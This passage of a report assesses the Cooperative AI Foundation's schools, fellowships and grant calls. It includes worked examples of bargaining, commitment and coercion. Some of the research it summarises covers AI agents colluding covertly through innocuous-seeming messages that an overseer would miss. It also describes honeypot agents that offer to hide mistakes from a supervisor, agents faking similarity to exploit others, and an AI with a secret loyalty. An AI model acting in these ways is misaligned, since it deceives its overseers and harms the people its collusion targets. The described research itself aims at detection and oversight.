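CAIF expects little prior knowledge, and people without a technical background can take part. It says past participants include a doctoral student in economics, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a lecturer in computer science. But applicants should be comfortable reading academic papers and have "some experience in beneficial AI", meaning work on making AI good for society. The second condition favours people already involved in AI safety over, say, an economist who studies cartels.

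People who have done well in the course may be invited directly to apply to the summer school. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August, so its participants had to wait until at least 2027 to apply. CAIF does not say in its description how many people have finished the course or how many went on to a summer school, so the description does not show whether this route works.

### A week in Toronto

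The 2026 school split its time roughly equally between lectures and projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) groups the lectures under three themes.

The first was how to choose a research problem. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, told participants to ask whether a problem will still matter as AI improves, and whether a solution could also help people do harm. The topics he recommended included "agentic inequality", the gap between people with capable AI agents and people without them, and detecting collusion between agents. Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spoke about games with more than one equilibrium. Two drivers on an unmarked road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but neither can work out from the payoffs alone which side the other will choose. Oesterheld suggested that researchers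 could look for changes that help whichever equilibrium the agents end up in, or improve how language models reason about questions such as what makes a bargain fair.

The second theme was norms, law and institutions. Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed online platforms that find proposals acceptable to opposing groups. A language model can write a new proposal instead of picking from a fixed list. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, asked how legal principles could guide AI systems, and why a powerful system would obey the law. Tan Zhi-Xuan of the National University of Singapore considered a future in which many different AI systems serve different people, and the institutions that would let them coexist.

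Under the third theme, building agents, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto presented tests of language-model agents in social dilemmas and possible reasons they fail to cooperate. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that researchers should stop assuming perfectly rational opponents. One of his methods, Policy-Space Response Oracles, keeps a set of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to do well against a mixture of the old ones, so the agent trains with many kinds of partner.

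Participants then formed teams, and each team planned a research project. Cecilia Tilli, by then at Allelo, first led a workshop on developing a theory of change for the projects. Later in the week, Hammond taught a session on research methods, and the teams did a red-teaming exercise to find weak points in the plans. Each team finished with a proposal. One was about how an AI system with a secret loyalty might behave among other agents, and another was about how well language models can guess a person's preferences when voting on that person's behalf.

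The Best Project Award went to Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri. They asked whether changing what two bargainers know could produce a "safe Pareto improvement".

### A bargain in which nobody can lose

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement, the idea in Oesterheld and Conitzer's workshop paper, leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the agents play.

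Suppose Ana and Ben each send an AI agent to divide £100, and each agent can demand £60 or £40. If the demands add up to £100, both get what they asked for. If both ask for £40, they split the remainder and get £50 each. If both ask for £60, they go to court and each loses £50. Before the talks begin, Ana and Ben agree to replace the court with a mediator, who would cost them £10 each.

| Demands (Ana, Ben) | Result with court | Result with mediator |
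|---|---|---|
| £40, £40 | £50, £50 | £50, £50 |
| £60, £40 | £60, £40 | £60, £40 |
| £40, £60 | £40, £60 | £40, £60 |
| £60, £60 | −£50, −£50 | −£10, −£10 |

In every row, each of them does at least as well with the mediator as with the court, so they don't need to know how likely a clash is. If a clash happens one time in ten, the agreement is worth £4 to each of them on average, and if it never happens, they lose nothing.

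Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition is that the agents bargain as they would have without the agreement. It matters here because a cheaper clash could lead them to demand £60 more often. When a clash means court, demanding £60 pays only if the other agent has less than a 10% chance of doing the same. With the mediator, that threshold rises to about 17%. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random with the same odds, each demands £60 with these probabilities. Ana and Ben would then average £49 each with the court but only about £48.33 with the mediator. To avoid this loss, they have to instruct their agents to bargain as if a clash still meant court, and each needs a way to check that the other has done so.

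The winning team applied this idea to bargaining in which the two sides meet only once and each lacks some information about the other. They proposed to look at changes in who knows what, rather than in how damaging a clash would be. Deals that would suit both sides often fail because of hidden information, so there may be a lot to gain. But it is hard to change who knows what without risking harm to one side. If a buyer proves that she can pay £100, the talks are less likely to fail, but she is also more likely to end up paying that much.

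The team's project is still a proposal. CAIF praised the team for combining ideas from across the week, including theory of change and the risk of backfiring. It is hard to say how much the school contributed, because Sauerberg, a PhD fellow, had already given CAIF's seminar on safe Pareto improvements in March and brought a poster on them to Toronto. The school may have helped by giving him three collaborators, but a joint paper would be better evidence of that than a prize.

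### Did the schools change anyone's plans?

CAIF's main evidence of the school's effect on attendees comes from a survey of the 2024 class. Tilli wrote in her introduction to the charity's impact report that 74% of attendees said the school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. The trustees repeat the figure in their annual report, but the auditors' opinion doesn't cover it because it applies only to the financial statements.

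Neither Tilli nor the trustees give the response rate or the wording of the question. 74% is 34 people if all 46 attendees answered, but only 17 if half of them did. The phrase "of attendees" suggests the larger number, but the Cooperative AI Foundation uses such terms loosely. In describing the survey of the 2024 retreat, its trustees refer once to a majority of "respondents" and once to a majority of "participants".

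The wording could matter just as much, since a question that offers only "increased" or "did not increase" will get different answers from one with a five-point scale that includes "decreased". The remaining 26% are also hard to interpret, because some may have found the field less interesting than they had hoped and others may have arrived already highly motivated.

A survey at the end of an event shows whether people enjoyed it, which sessions they found useful and how they feel as they leave. The 74% suggests that the school didn't put most people off, which is useful to know about an event for people choosing a career. But participants who have just spent four days with friendly hosts, often at the hosts' expense, tend to give generous answers. Motivation also fades, and a motivated student still needs a supervisor and a salary. CAIF would learn more by surveying the same people before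 the school and again a year or two later, and by asking what they were working on as well as how they felt.

Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral researcher, attended the 2025 summer school in Marlow and described it in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025). She presented a poster on "cooperative resilience", or how well a group of agents keeps cooperating when something disrupts it. On the last day, her team worked on how to measure whether an AI agent is truthful, and proposed looking at the relevant facts it leaves out. They found that the hard part was telling whether an agent had left something out for strategy, for safety or by accident.

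She was struck most by the other participants. She was energised to find "how many people around the world are pursuing similar ideas", and she wrote that she had come home with new collaborations. She published this two days after the school closed, so it has the same weakness as the survey. She had written a paper on cooperative resilience before she came, so the school helped her meet colleagues in a field she had already chosen, even though CAIF was still offering an introduction that year.

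## What do the fellowships offer, and who wins them?

Three of the four people on the winning team in Toronto already held a CAIF PhD fellowship. Sauerberg won his in the first round, for 2025, and Apinis and Agrawal won theirs in the second. The fellowship supports doctoral students who have, or will soon have, a university place. CAIF has also helped pay for shorter fellowships, in which people at any career stage work full-time with a mentor for about three months.

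### The terms of the PhD fellowship

Applicants must have, or expect to get, a place on a PhD programme at an accredited university anywhere in the world. They can study in any department as long as their research is on cooperative AI. They send a CV, a two-page research proposal and two reference letters, and answer a few short questions. CAIF staff and, where necessary, outside researchers screen the applications, then review in full those that pass.

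In its 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) said it would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, which Dafoe and colleagues had also treated as separate from cooperative AI. Work on helping people cooperate to build AI is also out of scope. CAIF rates research on agents that all share one goal lower, because it thinks the most important failures happen when goals differ. It is also less interested in narrow applications, such as coordinating self-driving cars, and in theory whose assumptions are too restrictive to apply to real systems.

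The funding has become less generous. CAIF's notice for the 2025 round, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, offered fellows up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees. The $40,000 was a ceiling on a student's total living stipend, so someone with $25,000 from a university could get another $15,000. In the full call, CAIF promised to renew this support for the length of the PhD. An answer further down the same page sets a limit of three years, but it mentions January 2026, so it probably dates from the next round.

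For 2026, CAIF limited the stipend to "exceptional candidates" and to three years, and stopped offering tuition. It calls the stipend holders Scholars and says they ranked in the top 1% of applicants. There were 240 applicants, so there were probably two or three Scholars. The other fellows get yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to CAIF events and access to its researchers.

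This change could save a lot of money. Sixteen full stipends would cost $640,000 a year before tuition, more than a quarter of what CAIF spent in 2024, while three would cost $120,000. The first cohort probably cost well below the maximum, since many PhD students already have a stipend.

The stipend may now have ended for new fellows. In the *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* call, which closes on 20 December 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists compute, conference and wellbeing budgets and access to a community of researchers, but no living stipend. It advertised the stipend in both earlier rounds, so the omission is probably deliberate. However, CAIF had not announced an end to the stipend on its blog by September 2026. The 2026 Scholars can keep theirs for up to three years, so CAIF may pay some stipends until about 2029.

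### The first thirty fellows

CAIF reported 177 applications for the first round in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, but two months later Tilli wrote that it had selected 16 fellows from 150. The larger figure is more likely to be right, because *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* described that year's 240 applications as an increase of 35%. The increase is about 36% from 177 but 60% from 150. CAIF has not explained the smaller figure, which may be a rough count or leave out incomplete applications.

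The table below also classifies the fellows, based on their biographies in the two announcements. Each fellow appears once under department or degree subject and once under main topic.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 (or 150) | 240 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 |
| Acceptance rate | 9.0% (or 10.7%) | 5.8% |
| **Department or degree subject** | | |
| Computer science, AI or machine learning | 9 | 6 |
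| Statistics, cognitive science or information | 0 | 3 |
| Economics | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 7 | 5 |
| **Main topic** | | |
| Machine learning and AI safety | 11 | 7 |
| Game theory, decision theory and social choice | 5 | 3 |
| Human–computer interaction, statistics and cognitive science | 0 | 4 |
| Economics | 0 | 0 |

Some fellows could go in more than one row. Kiriaki Fragkia, for example, works on both machine-learning theory and game theory. But moving a few people would not change the main result that, as far as their biographies show, none of the 30 came from an economics department. The 12 who named no department all described work on AI or computing. Two fellows had studied economics earlier, Julia Karbing alongside philosophy and Jennifer Za Nzambi alongside computer science.

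The second cohort was more varied. Dhara Yu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, studies how people and machines solve coordination problems by developing social norms. Joshua Ashkinaze, at the University of Michigan School of Information, tests whether people make better decisions after hearing perspectives simulated by AI agents. The game theorists in both cohorts came from the computer science side of game theory, as they did at the NeurIPS workshops.

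At least eight of the 16 fellows in the first cohort had a connection to CAIF, its staff or its grants. Chandler Smith was a research engineer at CAIF. Hannah Erlebach and Niklas Lauffer had written a paper with Hammond, its research director, and Clifton, who later became a trustee. Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker belonged to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which CAIF helped to set up with a $500,000 grant (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). Sauerberg had been a visiting scholar there. Daphne Cornelisse's supervisor, Eugene Vinitsky, received $150,974 from CAIF (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), and Zora Che had CAIF funding through another training programme.

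In a small field, the strongest applicants will often know the funder. External experts helped assess the applications, but CAIF did not explain in its announcement how it handled one from its own employee. These connections also suggest that the first round mostly reached people already in or near the field.

### What the fellows study

Lauffer, who did his PhD at Berkeley, studies how agents fail when their partners behave differently from those they trained with. For example, an AI driver that has practised only with cars that keep right may pass every test with those cars and still crash when it meets one that keeps left. Lauffer wants to find such failures in advance by testing agents with partners that their designers did not expect.

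Most of Lauffer's listed work on coordination predates the award in January 2025. His CV lists *Who Needs to Know?*, on the minimum that agents need to know to coordinate well, under 2023, and *Welfare Diplomacy*, a test of cooperation between language models that he wrote with Hammond and Clifton, under 2024. *Learning Task Decompositions for Multi-agent Teams* appeared at AAMAS in 2025, but conferences take submissions months ahead, so he and his co-authors had probably finished it before the award. The fellowship is more likely to have helped *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, though he wrote it with several of the same people as the 2023 paper.

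Lauffer did not depend on the Cooperative AI Foundation for a living. In the fourth year of his PhD, he had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. In *Fellows' Spotlight*, an interview the foundation published in July 2026, he said that the best part of its programme was the other fellows, who met at conferences, talked on Zoom and gave each other feedback. He has since finished his PhD and was due to join Google DeepMind to work on the safety of AI agents.

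Two of the projects CAIF chose for 2026 deal with collusion. One fellow plans to study the circuits that let AI agents coordinate covertly. A circuit is a group of connected parts inside a neural network that together perform a task. For example, two pricing agents might exchange messages that look harmless but contain a signal to keep prices high. An overseer who reads only the messages may miss it. A researcher with access to the networks can compare their internal activity when the agents collude and when they don't. The researcher can then switch off the parts that differ and check whether the collusion stops. Aashiq Muhamed, a machine-learning student at Carnegie Mellon, describes his fellowship project as building benchmarks that probe the internal mechanisms behind collusion as well as the behaviour.

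Another fellow plans to build a testbed in which several agents do research and development, along with tools for overseeing them. The tools include "honeypot" agents, which probe the others for signs of collusion. A honeypot might offer to hide another agent's mistake from a human supervisor and record whether that agent accepts. Refusals will be hard to interpret, because a capable agent may have recognised the trap.

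### Three months in Cape Town

From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, with money and research oversight from CAIF. The call, UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), was open to anyone from "outstanding undergraduates to professors". The organisers planned for 12 fellows and took 10. According to *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, they accepted about one in 100 applicants. The fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil.

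The mentors were Vincent Conitzer, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Zhijing Jin, Lewis Hammond, Joel Leibo, Michiel Bakker of MIT, Sahar Abdelnabi of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. The first five had already taken part in CAIF's other events or would do so that summer. Two PhD fellows from the 2025 cohort also helped, Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town as a research manager and Berker as an assistant mentor.

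AI Safety South Africa raised part of the money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, where it estimated the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends of $3,000 a month were the largest item, at 46%. Accommodation made up 10%, research managers' salaries 9% and computing 2%. At that rate, ten fellows would cost about $205,000, of which CAIF had pledged $100,000. The estimate predates the programme and omits the mentors' time, so the full cost was probably higher.

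Each fellow therefore cost about $6,800 a month, roughly twice the largest PhD stipend, but the money paid for different things. A PhD student already has a supervisor, a research plan and often an income, so CAIF can help for several years by paying for a conference trip or some computing time. This is cheap, but it only helps people whom a university has accepted or soon will. The Cape Town organisers provided a mentor, colleagues, housing and a choice of subjects, so someone new to cooperative AI could start at once. But the support ended after three months, and the fellows then had to find another post or return to their old one.

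Applicants could be new to cooperative AI but already experienced in research, and some had published at NeurIPS and other leading machine-learning conferences. There were so many applicants for each place that the organisers could choose people likely to produce something quickly.

### Two papers from the Cape Town fellows

Some of the Cape Town fellows presented their work at Stellenbosch University in March. The university's Policy Innovation Lab reports that Omer Ebead spoke about how agents can exploit each other, and Yves Bicker spoke about using reinforcement learning to study helpful dispositions. Two other projects, one by Akash Kundu and one by Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, had led to papers by August.

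*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models cooperate more when they learn that the other player is similar to them. Berker and Conitzer were also co-authors, so the team included a Cape Town fellow, a mentor and two PhD fellows.

The idea works in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Ana's and Ben's assistants faced. Suppose Ben's assistant makes the same choice as Ana's with probability *b* and otherwise defects. If Ana's assistant defects, Ben's does too, and she gets 0. If hers cooperates, she gets 1 with probability *b* and loses 0.5 with probability 1 − *b*, for an average of 1.5*b* − 0.5. Cooperation is therefore better when *b* is above one third.

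Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Ana's assistant has no influence over Ben's, so according to causal decision theory it should ignore the similarity and defect. According to evidential decision theory, it should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. The disagreement has mattered little in practice because people rarely meet anyone who thinks almost exactly as they do, but two AI agents may run on the same model.

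Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80% but never at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

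However, when the researchers calculated the scores from models' answers to existing tests, the choice of test hardly affected cooperation. The Gemini and Claude models even responded to scores that represented random noise. This was a serious weakness, because an agent that could fake a high score might persuade others to cooperate and then defect.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies the online debating system that Low and Duys later presented in Seoul. Each agent works from notes on an interview with its user and can join debates unprompted. Agents rank the statements that other agents propose, and a voting rule picks the winning statement from all the rankings.

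When Low and colleagues wrote the paper, the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. They measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

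The agents may have been repeating the language model's usual view instead of the user's, which would defeat the purpose of having a representative. The evidence is suggestive, but only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, while the platform's agents wrote 766 alone. People who asked for an interview may also have already had more unusual opinions.

### Partnerships with PIBBSS and MATS

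CAIF also supports early-career researchers through two established programmes. One is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which studies what natural intelligence can teach us about AI and also helped with the Cape Town fellowship. With CAIF's support, PIBBSS added a cooperative AI track of up to six places to its 2025 fellowship. It looked for people in behavioural economics, political science, anthropology and other fields that study cooperation, making the track CAIF's most direct attempt to recruit social scientists through a fellowship.

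It is hard to tell whether the attempt worked. In *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (July 2025), CAIF described the work of one PIBBSS fellow, Aron Vallinder, but did not give his discipline. Mentored by Edward Hughes, Vallinder studied whether groups of language-model agents develop stable norms of cooperation as they play economic games.

MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety. CAIF paid $34,147 for two scholars. That is about $17,000 each, slightly less than the estimated cost of a place in Cape Town. Both worked with Kleiman-Weiner. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has, and Che studied how well language models can judge their own knowledge and that of other models.

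Che was also in the first PhD cohort, and at least five other PhD fellows had been at MATS or were there when they won their fellowships. So CAIF often selects people whom other AI safety programmes have already found and trained. Since 2025, its research grants have also had a separate track for early-career researchers, according to *Research Grants 2025*.

Another fellowship will take place in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS plans to bring about 20 researchers, twice as many as in the first programme, but they will work on AI safety in general.

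## How do the grant calls choose what to fund?

In 2024 CAIF received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, a success rate below 1%. The three grants were worth £657,000 in total, less than half of what CAIF had budgeted for the year, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, so the foundation's rules affected what got funded more than competition for money did.

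In its 2024 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asked for up to five pages, a project plan and a budget, and noted that most applicants spent 20 to 30 hours on them. If all 350 applicants spent that long, they spent at least 7,000 hours in total, or more than 2,300 for every grant CAIF made.

### What counts as in scope

CAIF funds research on problems that involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent. As with the PhD fellowship, it generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. More research on loyalty would not have helped Ana and Ben, whose assistants were already loyal. Alignment still matters for cooperation, because an agent that ignores its user can't be trusted to keep the user's agreements, so excluding alignment work makes sense only if others fund it.

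Research on teams whose members share the same goal is eligible but tends to score low on impact, because CAIF worries more about agents whose goals differ. If two warehouse robots owned by the same company block an aisle, the company loses money and can reprogram them both. If the robots belong to rival companies, each company may gain by making the other's robot wait, and neither can impose a rule on the other.

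This is a reasonable way to rank most proposals, but systems with different owners can have the same objective. Two cars from different makers may both be designed to avoid a crash. They can still crash if neither can predict which way the other will turn, and no single company can fix that.

### Impact, neglect and harm

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, as many philanthropic organisations do. It defines importance as the work's likely contribution to cooperative AI systems, so a major theorem in economics could still rank low. The foundation's examples of large impact are tools that let very large populations make decisions together, and research on avoiding the worst conflicts involving AI, including military ones.

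Work is neglected if it probably wouldn't happen soon without the grant. CAIF is unlikely to fund research aimed at patents or commercially valuable results, for instance, because other investors will. Work is tractable if researchers have a good chance of making progress on it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that AI systems may gain harmful abilities as they become better at cooperating. This risk is hard to assess because many of the skills that help agents cooperate can also be used to hurt others.

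### One skill, two uses

Credible commitment is the clearest example. Suppose Ben offers to sell Ana goods for £80. They cost him £60 and are worth £100 to her, but he has to deliver first. Once Ana has the goods, her agent would do best not to pay, so Ben's agent refuses the deal.

Now Ana's agent can lock £200 of her money in an automatic account that returns the money only if the agent does what it has announced. The agent announces that it will pay on delivery. Breaking its word would save £80 and cost £200, so Ben's agent can rely on the promise. The sale goes ahead, and Ana and Ben each gain £20.

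Suppose Ana's agent can also delete Ben's customer records, which would cost her £5 and him £50. The agent demands £40 from Ben to leave them alone. Without the tool, the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would cost Ana £5 and gain her nothing. With the tool, backing down would cost her £200, so the threat is credible and Ben does better to pay £40 than to lose £50.

| Gains (Ana, Ben) | Without the tool | With the tool |
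|---|---|---|
| Sale | £0, £0 | £20, £20 |
| Threat | £0, £0 | £40, −£40 |

The tool works the same way in both rows, so a researcher who improved it for the sale would also have improved it for the threat.

CAIF aims for differential progress, which means helping cooperation more than coercion. In this example, a researcher could design the account to lock only when both sides sign. Ben would sign for the sale but not for the threat, so this design keeps the benefit and removes the harm.

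The same fix would not stop collusion, because two companies could sign a contract to keep their prices high without giving the customers who pay those prices any say. The Cooperative AI Foundation seems aware of this limit. In its 2024 strategy, it explained that it speaks of "control" rather than "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

### Can reviewers judge this in advance?

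To judge the original tool, a reviewer would need to know how people will use it. Ben gains £20 from each sale and loses £40 to each threat, so he comes out ahead only if sales are more than twice as common as threats. Nobody knows that ratio before the tool exists. The tool may also change the ratio by making previously empty threats profitable.

The reviewer would also have to decide what counts as a benefit. A successful threat moves £40 from Ben to Ana and leaves their total unchanged, while a sale adds £40 to it. A reviewer who looks only at the total would approve the tool no matter how common threats are, but one who cares about the victims might not. The reviewer can't settle this by citing CAIF's aim of raising "social welfare", because economists have several ways of weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

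Even a purely coercive use can have a defensive counterpart. Ben's agent could lock up money on a promise never to give in to threats. If Ana's agent sees this in time, it has no reason to threaten him. If both agents lock up their money without seeing what the other has done, Ana's agent deletes the records, she loses £5 and he loses £50. The result depends on who commits first and what the other can see. A researcher may not know these things when applying for a grant.

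Some cases are easier to judge, such as a method for detecting collusion, which helps the people who oversee agents more directly than it helps the agents. For 2025, CAIF gave high priority to research that evaluates agents' capabilities (what they can do) and propensities (what they tend to do) where these matter for cooperation. Evaluating agents is safer than building stronger ones, but it still carries some risk, because a test of how well an agent makes threats could also be used to train an agent to make them.

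In 2025 CAIF also gave a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities, including those that cooperation needs. CAIF was therefore still funding the measurements its reviewers would need to judge such risks well. When it explained its 2024 rejections, it discussed scope, priorities and quality, but mentioned no proposal refused as too dangerous. Reviewers can probably spot obviously reckless projects, but there is little reason to think they can rank the others by their risk of harm.

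### Why CAIF revised the programme

In line with its 2024 strategy of trying many things first, CAIF kept the scope of that year's call as wide as its mission allowed, set four deadlines and welcomed applicants from outside computer science. Staff and contractors screened the proposals. The better ones went to outside reviewers, typically two per proposal, and then to a committee of senior researchers. The committee made recommendations to the trustees, who decide on any grant above £50,000, according to CAIF's accounts.

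By December 2024 CAIF thought parts of this process had failed. It blamed itself for not explaining what cooperative AI was. It had accepted no proposals without conditions or revisions. Committee members had other jobs and changed from round to round, so they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was clearly accountable for the results. Reviewers spent much of their time on detailed feedback, which many applicants took as encouragement to resubmit ideas that CAIF would never fund, while several applicants whose ideas it liked never resubmitted.

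CAIF made four main changes for 2025:

- Applicants had to choose from a list of specific research areas.
- They first sent a proposal of up to two pages, and only the best could submit a full one, with feedback from reviewers along the way.
- CAIF's own staff took over the final recommendations, while outside advisers reviewed the shortlist and could dissent.
- A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. Here reviewers also considered how far the grant would help the career of a promising researcher.

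CAIF expected to save about 40% of the effort in the early stages by rejecting more proposals quickly. It accepted that it would lose a few good ones, arguing that exceptional proposals are easy to recognise and that the time was better spent on improving the strongest candidates. This is sensible for a small staff, but CAIF can't easily check how many good proposals it loses, because it doesn't see how the rejected projects would have turned out.

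The changes have mixed effects on newcomers. Two pages take an economist or a biologist much less time to write than five pages and a budget plan, and a list of topics makes it easier to see what CAIF wants. But someone from another discipline is more likely to describe a good idea in unfamiliar terms, and CAIF stopped giving feedback to most applicants it rejects at the first stage, so those who have misunderstood the field may never learn why they were rejected.

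The new process seems to have produced more grants. By 22 July 2025, CAIF had published three that began that year and said it had made four more, compared with three in all of 2024. Some of these may not have come through the call, and the three published ones were small, each under £100,000. CAIF had planned two rounds a year, but its website lists no research-grant deadline between 18 January 2025 and August 2026.

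Like many funders, CAIF supports people who also advise it. Three of its seven listed advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led projects it funded. Under the 2025 rules, advisers may apply, and outside reviewers play a larger part in assessing their applications. This reduces the risk of favouritism, though in a field this small the outside reviewers may also know the applicants.

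### Three ways for agents to fail

In February 2025 CAIF published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors. They divide the failures of interacting agents into three types:

- **Miscoordination:** agents want the same result but can't fit their actions together, like the two cars that turn the same way.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be, as Ana's and Ben's assistants did when both hoarded appointments.
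- **Collusion:** agents cooperate successfully at other people's expense, like pricing agents that keep prices high.

These categories make it easier to explain to a government or an AI company why testing each system separately isn't enough. CAIF had already used a draft this way in 2024, when it joined the consultation on a code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Its trustees report that later drafts of the code included most of CAIF's additions on multi-agent risks. This is more concrete evidence of influence than most of CAIF's programmes offer, although it comes from CAIF itself.

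The three types of failure also fit awkwardly with CAIF's grant rules. Only one of them, miscoordination, can occur in fully cooperative teams, and CAIF gives research on such teams lower priority. Including miscoordination as a type of failure is compatible with that ranking if companies can be expected to fix it among their own agents, but the two are harder to reconcile when the agents belong to different companies.

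### The $10 million call

The next call dealt with this problem by changing its emphasis. On 11 June 2026, CAIF, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic research funder), Google DeepMind and ARIA announced up to $10 million for research on the risks of many interacting agents, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* concentrates on agents that act for different people or organisations, whether or not their goals conflict, so a project on the two cars would fit better than it did in 2025.

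The Cooperative AI Foundation invited proposals in four areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic simulated environments, such as a virtual marketplace, in which researchers can repeat and compare experiments.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents develop abilities that no member has alone, and how such groups become unstable.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
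- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do together.

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a notice of the call from Technion, an Israeli university, explains that the areas are in this order because without good test environments, it is hard to compare progress in the other three. Applicants could combine areas, but the funders preferred depth to breadth.

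| | 2024 grants | 2025 grants | 2026 joint call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | As wide as the mission allowed | Listed research areas | Four research areas |
| Deadlines | Four | One, of two planned | One |
| Size of grant | From £10,000, no fixed maximum | The same, or up to £100,000 for early-career applicants | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million |
| Length | Up to two years | Up to two years | One to two years |
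| Who runs the process | CAIF | CAIF | Schmidt Sciences |

The funders consider fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, impact, feasibility, the team and the cost. They also consider "philanthropic fit", meaning whether some failure of markets or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This resembles CAIF's test of neglectedness. Risk of harm is not a separate criterion, although individual funders may add their own conditions. This gap is surprising because the call covers commitment systems, such as Ana's locked account. The funders reduce the danger somewhat by requesting stress tests of such systems rather than more powerful versions.

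Companies can join a project but can't lead one. Independent researchers may apply, but they need a nonprofit to manage the money if they win. Schmidt Sciences normally pays awards one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. This could make it harder to hire people for the full length of a project. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance when a university's rules require it.

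The call closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to notify applicants in the autumn. They do not appear to have announced any awards yet. The latest post listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, dated 9 September, is on another subject.

If the funders spend the full $10 million, it will be about twelve times the £657,000 of new grants that CAIF made in 2024, and about three times the combined value of the twelve grants it had listed by December of that year (roughly $3.1 million at the exchange rates of the time). The money would pay for ten of the largest awards or 33 at the limit of the lower tier.

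Most of the money probably comes from CAIF's partners. The partners did not say in their announcements how much each would contribute, but CAIF spent only £1.73 million on all its activities in 2024. It is also cutting costs elsewhere, and new fellows will get neither tuition nor a living stipend, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*.

### Did CAIF bring in the larger funders?

CAIF has some claim to credit for the joint call. Its 2024 strategy included working with other funders to show them how cooperative AI served their own priorities, and two years later four larger organisations joined it in a call on the subject. According to CAIF's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the foundation's report on multi-agent risks was one of three papers that inspired the call. The call also relies on an argument CAIF had made for years, that making each system safe by itself is not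 enough.

The other two papers, however, came from Google DeepMind and ARIA, which had both reached the subject through their own work. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) refers to the company's own research and to existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, and mentions CAIF only as a partner. Companies had also begun to deploy AI agents widely, which gave any funder of AI safety a reason to study how those agents interact.

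Other organisations support similar work. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* seeks prototypes that reduce collusion and deception between agents and help them negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents. This could mean that interest was growing independently of CAIF or that CAIF's ideas were spreading. The Foresight Institute uses the term "cooperative AI" and later hosted the Seoul workshop with CAIF.

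CAIF's influence on Google DeepMind is especially difficult to judge because two of its trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, and two of its advisers, Joel Leibo and Natasha Jaques, have posts there. CAIF's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* credits Graepel with co-writing two papers that launched the field. He and Dafoe had made the case for cooperative AI before CAIF existed, so they could have brought these ideas to DeepMind without it.

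CAIF probably influenced what the call covers more than whether the money was available. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA already had reasons to fund research on interacting agents. Without CAIF, they might have spent less of the money on research about agents with different owners.

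## What research came from the grants?

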